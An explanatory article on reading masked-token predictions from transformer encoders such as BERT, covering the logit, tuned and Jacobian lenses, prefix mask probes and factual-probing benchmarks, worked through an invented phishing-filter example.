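# Reading masked-token predictions as evidence of concepts in transformer encoders

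## Encoders, masked-token prediction and the two probes

A transformer encoder is a neural network that takes a text and returns a vector for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Engineers build spam filters, search tools and document classifiers on these vectors. People can't read the vectors directly, because each is a list of several hundred unlabeled numbers. But developers first train many encoders to guess missing words, and that training produces a component that turns vectors into words. Researchers apply this component to vectors from inside the network and read the words it produces. Suppose the encoder has just processed a fraudulent email and the word is "scam". It is hard to settle whether this shows that the encoder has the concept of a scam, especially if someone has retrained the encoder for a particular job since it last guessed words. Most of the experiments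 on this question date from before 2025 and used models that are small by present standards.

### Encoders and masked-token pretraining

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the encoder that much of this work builds on. The smaller of its two versions has 12 layers, about 110 million parameters and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Each layer takes in and outputs one vector per position, which in this version is 768 numbers long. A *hidden state* is the vector for one position after one layer. The *body* is the stack of layers that produces the hidden states, without any output module.

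Within a layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on the vectors at other positions. In a left-to-right model such as GPT, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, while in an encoder it can attend to the whole input. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), explains that the code for a left-to-right model sets the attention scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, and that an encoder omits this step. People therefore generally use encoders to interpret existing text rather than to write running text.

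Full attention also rules out the usual way of training a language model, which is to have it predict the next word, because the network can already see that word. Devlin and colleagues instead hid words and trained the network to restore them. They took the idea from the cloze procedure, which Wilson Taylor devised in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. They pick 15% of the token positions at random. At 80% of the picked positions they put a special mask token, written [MASK]; at 10% they put a random token from the vocabulary; and at the remaining 10% they leave the original token. Out of a thousand tokens, about 120 become masks, 15 are replaced with random tokens and 15 stay unchanged. The network is scored on all 150 of these positions, and the other 850 tokens serve only as context.

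An output module, the *masked-token head*, converts the last layer's hidden state at each picked position into a score for every item in the vocabulary, essentially by comparing that state with a stored vector for each item. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and training lowers the average of −log P(original token) over the picked positions. Training updates the body and the head together, so each adapts to the other.

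The three-way split is used because mask tokens do not occur in the texts that people later give the encoder, and a network trained to predict only at masks might do little of use at other positions. Since any token might be a random substitute, and any position might be scored, the network has to maintain a usable representation of every position in context. The prediction head was trained mostly at masks, where it had to predict a word absent from the text. It was trained less at ordinary words, and half the time the right answer there was the word already in place. An investigator who wants the network to predict a word rather than repeat the one in the text therefore has good reason to insert a mask.

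Many tasks need one vector for the whole text, and reducing many vectors to one is called *pooling*. One way is to take the sum or the mean of the last layer's hidden states. BERT instead has a special classification token at the front of every input, and the token's final hidden state represents the whole text. In PaddleNLP, an open-source language library, BERT's pooling step passes this hidden state through one more layer of weights and a squashing function (tanh). BERT's second pretraining task also used the classification position, to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text. Devlin and colleagues warn that the vector at this position is not a meaningful sentence representation before the model is fine-tuned.

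### Fine-tuning and the discarded head

An encoder that has been pretrained but not yet fine-tuned is the *base model*. Fine-tuning continues its training on labelled examples of a particular task and yields a *fine-tuned encoder*. For classification, a new head replaces the masked-token head. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual of a widely used software library, says that a warning about unused and randomly initialised weights is normal at this point. The new head used by Devlin and colleagues has one weight for each pair of label and vector component, so a two-way classifier on the smaller BERT adds only 1,536 weights to a body with roughly a hundred million parameters.

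Practitioners differ in how much they change the body during fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues update every parameter. Jurafsky and Martin report that small changes, often confined to the last few layers, usually suffice in practice, and that some practitioners freeze the body altogether. If the body is frozen, the old masked-token head would still fit it exactly. Otherwise, fine-tuning changes the body without training it to stay compatible with that head.

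A fine-tuned classifier therefore cannot produce words. It outputs one number per label. To get a word, an investigator has to attach a word-prediction head, and the obvious choice is the base model's, which has the right dimensions and can be reused without further training. With this *borrowed head*, the predicted word depends on two models with different training histories.

### The logit lens

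The *logit lens* is a way to read hidden states as words. The blogger nostalgebraist described it in a 2020 post about GPT-2, titled *interpreting GPT*. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its largest version represents each position by 1,600 numbers. A matrix turns the input tokens into vectors of that length, 48 layers modify them, and the same matrix, transposed, turns the final vectors into raw scores over the vocabulary, called logits. To use the logit lens, an investigator applies this last step early, for example after the twelfth layer, and looks at which tokens score highest. Doing this at every layer gives a column of words for each position.

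Such a column is not guaranteed to make sense. The post describes a hypothetical network that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotates its vectors at every layer. The vectors would keep all their information, but the lens would return gibberish. The lens is more likely to work on a transformer because each layer adds its result to the vector it received, which tends to keep all the layers in one coordinate system. nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" as a caution, expecting the hidden states to contain other information that scores over tokens would not reveal.

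Later methods keep the output step and change what comes before it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) adds a learned correction for each layer. The more recent J-Lens, which *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes in its survey of these methods, maps intermediate states into the final layer's space before reading them. Researchers developed these methods around models that predict the next token, so they have to be adapted for an encoder. The masked-token head becomes the output step, and the natural place to apply it is at a mask.

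### The prefix mask probe

The other method changes the input and leaves the layers alone. An investigator writes a short phrase containing one mask, places it before the text of interest, and runs the combined text through the encoder. A masked-token head then ranks the vocabulary using the last layer's hidden state at the mask. The investigator can look at the top few words, or choose a *label word* in advance to stand for a concept and record its score. *Prefix mask probe* is a descriptive name for this procedure, which has no settled term in the literature.

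The prefix probe derives from fill-in-the-blank tests of knowledge, such as the one that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* from sentences like "Dante was born in [MASK]". In the protocol defined by the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a frozen model ranks the items of its vocabulary by how probably they fill the gap. The sentence is the entire input in those tests, which aim to measure what the model learned in pretraining. In the prefix probe, the sentence stays the same while the text after it varies, and the predictions are meant to show how the encoder represents that text. The methods can also differ in what the head is attached to. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of fill-in-the-blank tests, separates those that leave the model's pretrained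 parameters unchanged from those that adapt them first. If the parameters are unchanged, the head is still attached to the body it was trained with, so the problem with borrowed heads does not arise.

The closest published precedent for the prefix probe's form comes from text classification. In *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, Schick and Schütze (2020) turned restaurant reviews into cloze questions by putting "It was [MASK]." in front of them, and assigned one word to each star rating, from "terrible" to "great". They called the function that turns an input into a text with exactly one mask a pattern, and the function that gives each label its own word a verbalizer. The prefix probe uses both, though often with a looser choice of words. But Schick and Schütze then trained the model on these questions, whereas a probe uses a model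 that has not been trained on the phrase. *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (2021) notes that with an encoder, each label's word must be a single token, and this restriction also applies to the probe. If the vocabulary holds "phishing" only in fragments, the model cannot predict it at a single mask.

The prefix works in an encoder because the mask can attend to text that comes after it. Putting the same phrase before an email fails in a left-to-right model, which predicts the missing word using only the text before it, "This message is a". A bank fraud email and a dinner invitation would therefore get exactly the same list of words. Putting the phrase after the email fixes this. An encoder allows either order, and Schick and Schütze used both.

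Because attention in an encoder runs in both directions, the email's tokens can also attend to the prefix, so adding the prefix slightly changes the hidden states under observation. In a left-to-right model, a phrase added after the email leaves the email's hidden states unchanged.

The two methods are easy to combine. Inserting the prefix and then applying the head to the mask's hidden state after every layer shows the depth at which a word first appears.

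### The phishing case

Suppose a company fine-tunes a base encoder on emails that its staff have marked as phishing or legitimate. Phishing emails imitate messages from senders such as banks or employers to obtain passwords or money. The classifier takes the encoder's output at the classification position and returns a probability that the email is phishing. An investigator wants to know what the encoder has learned. She picks an email that the classifier flags, a notice that an account will close unless the customer confirms a password today. When she replaces the classifier with the base model's masked-token head and prepends "This message is a [MASK]." to the email, the top prediction for the masked word is "scam".

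The example is invented, but the reasoning that follows such a result is familiar. "The filter recognises scams" is a natural report of it, and that sentence can carry any of four claims:

1. The base model associates text of this kind with the word "scam".
2. The hidden state at the mask contains information that the email is a phishing attempt.
3. Fine-tuning put that information there.
4. The classifier uses that information when it flags the email.

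The claim about association concerns only the base model, so the investigator can test it without the fine-tuned encoder. She can run the same prefix and email through the base model with its own head, and repeat this over many emails. Pretraining text contains many discussions of scams, often alongside quoted examples, so it would not be surprising if "scam" were the top prediction there too. If it were, she would not yet have learned anything about the company's training from the original result.

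The reading is evidence that the hidden state contains the information only if it depends on the email. The phrase "This message is a" makes some nouns more likely than others whatever email follows it, and the head may also be biased towards certain words. So she needs to put the same prefix before emails of both classes and check that the scores for "scam" separate them. She also needs legitimate emails that resemble the fraudulent ones, such as a real bank's warning about a deadline, which has the same urgency and vocabulary. If the reading rises for both, it may be tracking urgency rather than fraud.

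Attributing the information to fine-tuning requires comparing the encoder before and after fine-tuning, with the same email, prefix and head. Even then, a change in the score has two possible explanations: fine-tuning may have added information about phishing, or it may have shifted the hidden states so that the old head predicts a different word from information that was already there.

Probing alone cannot show that the classifier uses the information a probe detects. That takes a *causal test*, in which the investigator changes a hidden state in a way that should remove or reverse the information, then measures whether the classifier's output changes as predicted. The filter might flag this email because of the form of a link, while the prediction "scam" at the mask is left over from pretraining and has no effect on the classification. A classifier can also rely on a pattern for which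 the vocabulary has no word.

The phishing case has one more difficulty. The investigator read the hidden state of a mask in a phrase she prepended to the email, but the filter in the company's mail system receives the email alone, so that hidden state does not exist. The classifier takes its vector from the classification position. The results of a causal test that altered only the mask's hidden state would therefore apply only to inputs with the added phrase. To draw conclusions about the deployed filter, she has to find the same information in the hidden states of the email without the phrase and intervene on it there.

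## How a hidden state is turned into token scores at each layer

In the phishing case, the masked-token head turns the hidden state at the mask into a score for the word "scam". The head is itself a small network, and some of what it adds to a reading is unrelated to the email.

### Inside BERT's head

The head takes one hidden state h, which in the smaller BERT is a list of 768 numbers. A dense layer multiplies h by a 768-by-768 matrix W and adds a vector b, so each of the 768 results mixes all of the inputs. A function called GELU then acts on every number separately. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero: 3 becomes about 2.996, and −3 becomes about −0.004. Layer normalisation follows. It subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each number by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. The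 result is a transformed state z:

z = LayerNorm(GELU(W h + b))

To score a vocabulary item v, the head takes the dot product of z with the item's embedding e(v), which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Then it adds a bias c(v), one learned number per token:

score(v) = e(v) · z + c(v)

The embeddings are the same vectors that represent tokens at BERT's input, so the head has few weights of its own: about 590,000 in the dense layer, a gain and an offset for each of the 768 components, and one bias for each of the roughly 30,000 tokens.

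A single score means little, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. For "scam" and "letter", the difference is

score(scam) − score(letter) = [e(scam) − e(letter)] · z + [c(scam) − c(letter)]

This gap equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two words' probabilities, and only its first term depends on the email. If, with invented numbers, the first term is 3.1 for the fraudulent email and the biases contribute −1.1, the gap is 2.0 and "scam" is about 7.4 times as probable as "letter". For a dinner invitation, the first term might be −0.9, which makes the gap −2.0 and "letter" about 7.4 times as probable as "scam". Subtracting the second gap from the first cancels the biases, so the remaining 4.0 comes entirely from the change in z. A standing preference for one of the words can easily decide which ranks higher for a given email, but it can't account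 for the difference between the two emails.

### The same step in GPT-type models

The output step of a GPT-type model is shorter. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* writes the logit lens for such models as a normalisation followed by one matrix:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W_U

W_U holds one vector per token, and there is no dense layer or GELU before it. The difference between two words' scores therefore depends on one fixed direction in the hidden state, apart from the centring and rescaling in the normalisation. BERT has no such fixed direction because the slope of GELU depends on its input. The same change to h may raise the score of "scam" a lot for one email and barely for another. BERT also compares its token embeddings with z rather than h, so searching for the embedding of "scam" directly in BERT's hidden states would skip the step that makes the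 two comparable.

The dense layer is also a weak point when the head is applied to earlier layers. In pretraining, it learned to convert hidden states from the last layer only, so at layer 5 it receives a kind of vector it was not trained on.

BERT's layers add a second source of mismatch. Each layer has two sublayers, one for attention and one feed-forward network. If x is the vector entering a sublayer and F is what the sublayer computes, the two designs differ in where they normalise:

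- GPT-2 outputs x + F(LayerNorm(x)).
- BERT outputs LayerNorm(x + F(x)).

In GPT-2, each sublayer adds an update to the hidden state without otherwise changing it, so the last hidden state is exactly an earlier one plus the sum of all later updates. The logit lens amounts to setting that sum to zero. BERT normalises the running total after every sublayer, or twelve times between layer 6 and layer 12. Each normalisation rescales the vector, multiplies its components by different learned gains and adds offsets, so the state at layer 6 would change by layer 12 even if every later sublayer added nothing. The lens leaves out these normalisations along with the updates. Normalising so often partly compensates for this, since it tends to keep the size of hidden states within bounds from layer to layer.

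Belrose and colleagues say they designed their lens, like the logit lens, mainly for models that normalise before each sublayer. They leave one OPT model out of their plots because it normalises after each sublayer. Their measurements therefore show what can go wrong with a lens, and how badly, but don't give figures for BERT.

### Masks, ordinary words and the classification position

The head applies the same formula at every position, but it was not trained the same way at every position. Before the first layer, the hidden state at a mask combines the mask token's embedding with vectors for its position and text segment, and contains no information from any word in the text. With a fixed prefix, this starting state is identical for every email, so anything that later distinguishes one email from another at the mask must have arrived through attention. Din and colleagues (2023) point out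 in *Jump to Conclusions* that the input token at the position being read is always the same in masked prediction, whereas it varies in next-token prediction.

When pretraining scored a position that showed an ordinary word, that word was equally often the original or a random token, and this split determines how strongly the head should favour the visible word. If a word has probability p in its context, an untouched position shows it with probability p, and a random replacement shows it with a probability of about 1 in 30,000. The odds that the visible word is the right answer are therefore 30,000 × p to 1, or 300 to 1 for a word with a probability of only 1%. A well-trained head should repeat almost any word that fits. If the investigator reads the position of "password" in the email, she will mostly get "password", whether the sender is a bank or a thief.

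The masked-token head can rank the whole vocabulary at the classification position, because it can multiply any 768 numbers by its weights. But pretraining never compared its predictions at that position with a correct word. This complicates the phishing case, because the company's filter takes its vector from there.

### Reading BERT layer by layer

In *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, Aoyama and Schneider (2022) applied BERT's own prediction head to the hidden state of a masked token at every layer. They used 3,813 sentences from English web reviews and masked each of the 55,590 tokens in turn. For each mask, they took one prediction from the smaller BERT's embedding layer and one from each of its 12 transformer layers, for a total of 722,670 predictions. They counted how often the top prediction was the original word and how often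 it had the same part of speech.

The expected layer summarises depth in one number. It is the average of the layer numbers, weighted by how much accuracy each layer added over the one before. If all layers contributed equally, it would lie near layer 6. It was 3.68 for part of speech and 5.22 for the exact word. Accuracy on part of speech rose early and levelled off around the middle of the network, while accuracy on the exact word climbed fairly steadily to the end.

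One of their examples is a review that says "they fixed my garage doors", with "garage" masked. At layer 3, the top predictions were mostly general adjectives such as "own" and "new", although "prison" and "hospital" also appeared. At layer 6, "bedroom" and "parking" had moved up the ranking. At layer 12, the top two predictions were "car" and "garage".

The averages combine kinds of word that differ widely. The expected layer for recovering the exact word was 3.11 for determiners such as "the", 7.53 for nouns and 8.05 for proper nouns. Aoyama and Schneider suggest that BERT needs more layers when more words could fill the gap, but they call their explanations speculative. Since "scam" is a noun, it would not be surprising if it were missing from the top of the list at layer 4, even for an email where BERT predicts it confidently at the final layer.

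The study introduces no new trained component, so the right answers can't come from a classifier that learned the task. It also shows that BERT's head can produce sensible words well before the last layer, despite the dense layer and the repeated normalisation. Wrong answers are harder to interpret because, as Aoyama and Schneider acknowledge, pretraining fitted only the last layer to this head, so low accuracy in the middle layers may reflect that mismatch rather than missing knowledge. Word accuracy would also climb steadily whether BERT computes the word gradually or computes it early and then gradually converts it into a form the head can read.

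### Bias, echoes and learned translators

Separating those two possibilities requires a measure of how much the lens itself distorts a reading. To get one, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability that the logit lens gave each token in the vocabulary over a large body of text, and did the same for the model's final output. If the lens were unbiased, the two averages would agree for every token. The researchers measured the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

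For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, a next-token model with 2.7 billion parameters, the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits. This means that the lens's average probability for a token was typically about 16 to 32 times lower than the model's, taking a geometric mean over tokens weighted by the model's average probabilities. For comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

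A bias this large weakens the case for reading the column of words as a series of guesses, one per layer, that improve as evidence comes in. If an investigator can predict, without seeing the text, that certain tokens will gain probability towards the last layers, then part of that gain does not come from evidence in the text.

In two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top word was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. This error is easy to spot in a model that should predict the next word. At an unmasked word in BERT, repeating the input would look like a correct answer. Masked positions are safer because the input there is the mask token, which is never the right answer in pretraining.

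Belrose and colleagues trace the distortion to two causes. First, later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, and a lens that drops their updates loses this constant. Second, the coordinates drift. A few components of the hidden state vary enormously, and they are spread unevenly over the layers. Even after removing those components, the researchers found that the patterns of variation in two layers became less alike the further apart the layers were. Their remedy is a *translator* for each layer, a learned matrix A and a learned vector b placed in front of the usual output step:

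TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

The vector b can restore the missing constant, and the matrix A can undo the drift. Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts A and b to bring the prediction from layer ℓ as close as possible to the model's final prediction for the same text. The target is the model's output even when that output is wrong, so training does not reward a translator for predicting the true next word more accurately than the model. For the smaller BERT, a translator's matrix would need about 590,000 weights, while a new matrix of token vectors would need about 23 million at each layer. Training an entire head per layer also makes it harder to tell what the head has learned by itself.

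Across the models tested, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the plain logit lens, meaning that it assigned higher probability to the actual text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it was also much less biased. In an example from that model, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens gave readable predictions from the same hidden states. Much of the information missing from the logit lens's output was therefore already in the hidden states, and a linear correction could recover it.

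The translators also transferred fairly well to a fine-tuned model. Belrose and colleagues trained a set on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On one collection of text, the transferred translators diverged from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than translators trained on Vicuna itself. On another, the difference was not significant. But this test used Vicuna's own output matrix. A phishing classifier has no output matrix for words, so the result does not justify pairing the classifier with the base model's head.

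### Corrections and readings on other encoders

Most of this evidence comes from next-token models, but Din and colleagues also tested BERT. Their method replaces the layers after layer ℓ with a single matrix that maps states at layer ℓ to the last layer. They compare it with the logit lens, which passes the state on unchanged. For BERT, they used a pretrained masked-token head and read predictions at masked positions. The overall trends across layers resembled those for next-token prediction in GPT-2, which suggests that the change in readings with depth is not limited to models that process text from left to right.

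A larger test used protein models, which treat a protein as a text written in about twenty amino acids. Many of them learn by restoring masked amino acids, much as BERT restores masked words. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) studied 26 models from seven families, including the masked encoder ESM2 in sizes up to 15 billion parameters. They trained translators on 435,458 protein sequences, using only masked positions for models that learn by masking or a related objective. They then used the translators to read the models' predictions for 40 other proteins at each layer. In ESM2, the predicted distribution moved slowly with depth towards that of the final layer, and agreement with the final layer on the top amino acid rose in the later layers.

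Siji and colleagues used the tuned lens to read amino-acid sequences. For two models that also accept a protein's three-dimensional structure, they used the plain logit lens on structure alone and on sequence and structure together. The trends were similar, but the study does not show how the two lenses compare on the same hidden states.

Siji and colleagues also checked layer readings against laboratory data from ProteinGym, a collection of 217 sets of measurements of how mutations affect proteins. For each mutation, they masked the affected position and subtracted the log-probability of the original amino acid from that of the mutant, which gives the same score gap as the one between "scam" and "letter". They calculated this gap at every layer with the model's standard head and no further training. In ESM2, the gaps tracked the measurements more closely in deeper layers, and in versions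 with 650 million parameters or more, most of the improvement came before the final layers. An unmodified head can therefore extract useful information from the intermediate layers of a masked encoder, although choosing among twenty amino acids is easier than choosing among BERT's 30,000 tokens.

Another of their models, ESM3, behaved differently, with readings that hardly improved over roughly the first 60% of layers. That result alone could mean the head failed to read early states. But Siji and colleagues also skipped layers one at a time and measured the effect on later computation, a test that needs no word or amino-acid readout. Skipping early layers of ESM3 had comparatively little effect, while skipping middle and later layers had more. This agreement makes it more plausible that the early readings reflect what ESM3 computes in those layers and not just a poor fit between the head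 and the early layers.

Some encoders are paired with a decoder that writes text from the encoder's output. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, use the whole decoder as the output step. They stop the encoder at layer i, apply the usual normalisation to its states, and let the decoder generate text from them. They asked three sizes of the question-answering model Flan-T5 for the capitals of all 193 United Nations member states. When the prompts used capital letters, every size did better from some intermediate layer than from the top one. With lowercase prompts, the top layer was best. For Colombia, one model correctly answered "Bogotá" from layer 12, gave "Buenos Aires" from layer 19, and was right again from layer 24.

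The method can't be used on BERT, which has no decoder, but it reveals a risk that applies there too. Langedijk and colleagues also trained a small model to find truth values that satisfy logical formulas. Given hidden states from the model's first two layers, the decoder wrote answers that were nearly always in the correct format but no more accurate than chance. The format was correct even when they fed the decoder random noise, so it came from the decoder itself. BERT's head likewise ranks some word first for any vector it receives, so an English word at the top of the list is not evidence that the vector held usable information.

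### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-Lens, which replaces the trained translator with a measurement of cause and effect inside the model. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each number in a final hidden state changes when someone nudges each number in an earlier one. Let h(ℓ, t) be the state at layer ℓ and position t. The lens averages these slopes over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

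J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ at or after t

The lens then multiplies the hidden state by J(ℓ) and applies the model's usual normalisation and output matrix. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the logit lens as the special case in which J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged. The two lenses are identical at the last layer.

The measured slopes avoid a weakness of trained translators. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited him to write, that a translator learns which final states usually follow a given early state, so it also picks up associations that later layers have yet to compute. In the phishing case, it might produce "scam" at layer 3 because texts with banks and passwords tend to lead to that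 prediction, even though nothing at layer 3 represents fraud yet. A small nudge makes later layers much less likely to add such associations, so its effect should stay closer to what the state already contains.

According to Gurnee and colleagues, the Jacobian lens recovers meaningful words from earlier layers where the logit lens gives uninterpretable ones, although its readings remain noisy in roughly the first third of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, adds that the Jacobian lens, like the older lenses, works mainly one token at a time.

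An independent test on GPT-2 did not find that the Jacobian lens outperformed the logit lens. The tester, a self-described beginner, rebuilt the method for the models with 124 and 355 million parameters and used 60 held-out prompts to compare how highly each lens ranked the model's own top token. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger. It was also better at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which the Jacobian lens should do well. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

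Nanda's review offers part of an explanation. He reports that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to a single token only mildly outperform the logit lens on the paper's quantitative tests, and that most of the gain comes from including later tokens. The Jacobian lens would then have little advantage in a test on the next token, but this doesn't explain why it also did worse on later tokens. The choice of model may also have mattered. Belrose and colleagues found that the plain logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, which leaves less for any correction to improve, and the GPT-2 models in the test are far smaller than those for which others report success. Nanda, for example, says he replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, which has 27 billion parameters. There is no known reply to the GPT-2 test from Gurnee and colleagues, and one informal test on two small models is weak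 grounds for rejecting the method in general.

Both the original experiments and the GPT-2 test used left-to-right models, also called decoders. The average over later positions relies on that order, but attention in an encoder runs in both directions. The obvious adaptation for an encoder would measure how the mask's state at layer ℓ affects the mask's own final state, and then apply BERT's full head. It would need separate validation before anyone used it on a phishing filter.

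### When a reading fails

Suppose the investigator applies the head at the mask after every layer and sees only punctuation through layer 8, then "scam" from layer 9 onwards. The explanation is certain at the embedding layer, where the mask's state is the same for every email and so contains no information about this one that any lens could recover.

She can train a translator for the layers in between on ordinary text, using the base model's body and head. If readable words then appear at layer 6 and the score gap separates phishing emails from legitimate ones, the problem was the raw head. She would still have to check that the translator isn't predicting what later layers compute, for example by using a method with no trained mapping. If the gap is the same for both kinds of email even with the translator, the representation is the more likely explanation. Even then, the result covers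 only information that a linear translator can map to the model's final prediction at that mask.

If the same words keep appearing whatever the email says, the lens is probably the cause. The head's constants favour some tokens everywhere, and drift between layers can favour others. Comparing the scores of the same two words across emails removes the effect of the constants, as the score formula shows, but not that of drift, which changes the dense layer's input. When the lens predicts the ordinary word already at a position, no correction is needed, because pretraining rewarded that prediction.

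Sometimes a word appears in the middle layers and is gone at the end. Drift or a real change in the hidden state could cause this. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list. If "scam" ranked first at layer 8 and was replaced by "reminder" at layer 12, a translator that still found "scam" at layer 8 would support the view that the information was there. This would not show that the later layers had discarded it, since they might have kept it in a form that no longer favours the word.

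## What the prompt contributes to a masked-token prediction

The phrase "This message is a [MASK]." makes most of BERT's vocabulary unlikely even with no email after it. The article "a" requires a singular noun that begins with a consonant sound, which lowers the probability of "invitation" and "advertisement" relative to "letter" and "scam". The full stop after the mask makes adjectives such as "fraudulent" less likely, because no noun follows for them to modify. The word "message" makes nouns for kinds of message more likely. "Scam" meets all these conditions even when the encoder receives no email.

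Several things therefore influence which word the model predicts. Common words start with an advantage, part of which is stored in the head's per-token biases. The grammar of the phrase also favors some words over others. The email may contain the word, so the model can copy it. Finally, the model can draw on what it infers about the email from its text, and only this influence bears on whether the encoder represents fraud.

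A single function word in the prompt can greatly change the predictions. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, compared two prompts that ask BERT which office a person held. BERT predicted "bishop" for 9.5% of the people when their names were followed by "has the position of [MASK]", and for 50.9% when the phrase was "has the position of a [MASK]". "Bishop" was the correct answer for 27.3%.

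### LAMA and the lower bound

That comparison uses LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank test of factual knowledge by Petroni and colleagues. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, born in, Florence. For most of the test, the researchers wrote one template by hand for each relation. The model ranks about 21,000 single-token candidates for the mask, and its answer counts as correct if the object ranks first. Later work mostly uses one part of the test, with 41 relations from the Wikidata knowledge base and up to 1,000 facts for each. The larger version of BERT got 32.3% of these facts right.

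Petroni and colleagues interpreted such a figure as a lower bound on what the model knows, because a fact that BERT misses with one template might appear with another. This assumes that a correct answer shows the model had the fact. Their own results give reason to doubt that, since always answering with the most frequent object for each relation would score 22.0%. BERT scored far above this baseline on one-to-one relations such as capitals (74.5% against 1.8%), but only slightly above it on relations in which both sides can have many partners, such as shared borders (24.3% against 22.0%).

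Petroni and colleagues also found that accuracy was higher for objects that occurred more often in BERT's training text, while the subject's frequency made no such difference. We would expect this if word frequency produced some of the correct answers. They warned that BERT might have learned which names occur together without understanding the sentences.

### What a prompt can learn by itself

Because hand-written templates may give too low an estimate, researchers have searched for better prompts. Some collected paraphrases and kept those that worked best on a separate set of facts. Another method, AutoPrompt, assembles a prompt from individual tokens that raise the probability of the right answers. Zhong and colleagues dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of words. Their method, OptiPrompt, inserts a few free vectors into BERT's input and trains only those vectors, using 800 facts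 per relation. For the smaller BERT, this raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% with the hand-written templates to 48.6%.

They then trained prompts for a network with BERT's architecture but random weights, which cannot have stored any facts. On a reduced version of the test, trained prompts scored 50.8% with the pretrained network and 19.9% with the random one. Almost all of the random network's correct answers came from repeating the most common object in the training facts. This works very well for some relations. For example, Antarctica is the correct continent for 72% of the places in the set.

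The random network can understate how much a prompt has learned, because a prompt may exploit the training facts more easily when the network already has useful weights. The difference between 50.8 and 19.9 may therefore not all be knowledge. AutoPrompt got nothing right with the random network, but for six relations its prompts made pretrained BERT give the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One of these prompts puts "explorers voting municipal", an arrow and "consecrated" between the person's name and the mask, and BERT answers "bishop" for everyone.

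Zhong and colleagues also divided LAMA into 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. A fact counted as easy if at least one of three simple or partly erased models could predict it after training on the other facts. OptiPrompt beat the hand-written templates by 34.1 percentage points on the easy facts and by 8.7 on the hard ones. Most of the improvement came from answers that a model could guess from the training facts, but the gain on hard facts suggests that better prompts also recover some additional knowledge. The researchers caution that other patterns in the training facts might predict some of the hard facts too.

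An investigator who writes one phrase and keeps it does not train anything. But if she tries twenty phrases and keeps the one that most often yields "scam" for phishing emails, she is running a small prompt search by hand. She may have chosen the phrase that most strongly favours "scam" whatever email follows it, so she needs to test it on emails she did not use to choose it, including legitimate ones.

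### Predictions that follow the prompt

Hand-written templates also bias predictions strongly towards certain answers, even though nobody has optimised them on training facts. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced a second test, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations as LAMA. Within each relation, every possible answer is correct equally often, so a model can't raise its score by favouring common answers. The precision of the larger BERT fell from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on WIKI-UNI. On average, the five most frequent correct answers for a relation accounted for 7.78% of the WIKI-UNI questions, but BERT's five most frequent predictions accounted for 52.18%.

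Cao and colleagues also removed the subject from the prompt. Given "[MASK] was born in [MASK].", BERT can base its prediction at the second mask only on the phrase. In more than half of the relations, the distribution of these prompt-only predictions had a correlation above 0.6 with the distribution for real subjects. The prompts with the best scores were those whose prompt-only predictions happened to match the answers in the test. On LAMA's questions about where people had worked, "was born in" scored 40.25%, while "used to work in" scored only 11.01%.

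"Knowledgeable or Educated Guess? Revisiting Language Models as Knowledge Bases" concludes that BERT mostly makes guided guesses and that masked models are not reliable sources of facts. But the subject of each question matters more than this conclusion might suggest. A model that gave the same answer to every WIKI-UNI question in a relation would be right at most 1.68% of the time on average, and BERT's precision was almost ten times that. The prompt alone cannot produce this difference, though some of it may come from superficial clues in the subject, such as an Italian-sounding name that leads to "Rome".

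Cao and colleagues also added ten solved examples before each question, which raised precision on LAMA from 30.36% to 36.23%. The improvement came almost entirely from predicting the right kind of word, such as a city where the question calls for one. When they ranked the correct answer only against words of the same kind, it moved up in 33.05% of cases, stayed in place in 35.47% and moved down in 31.47%, which is close to random.

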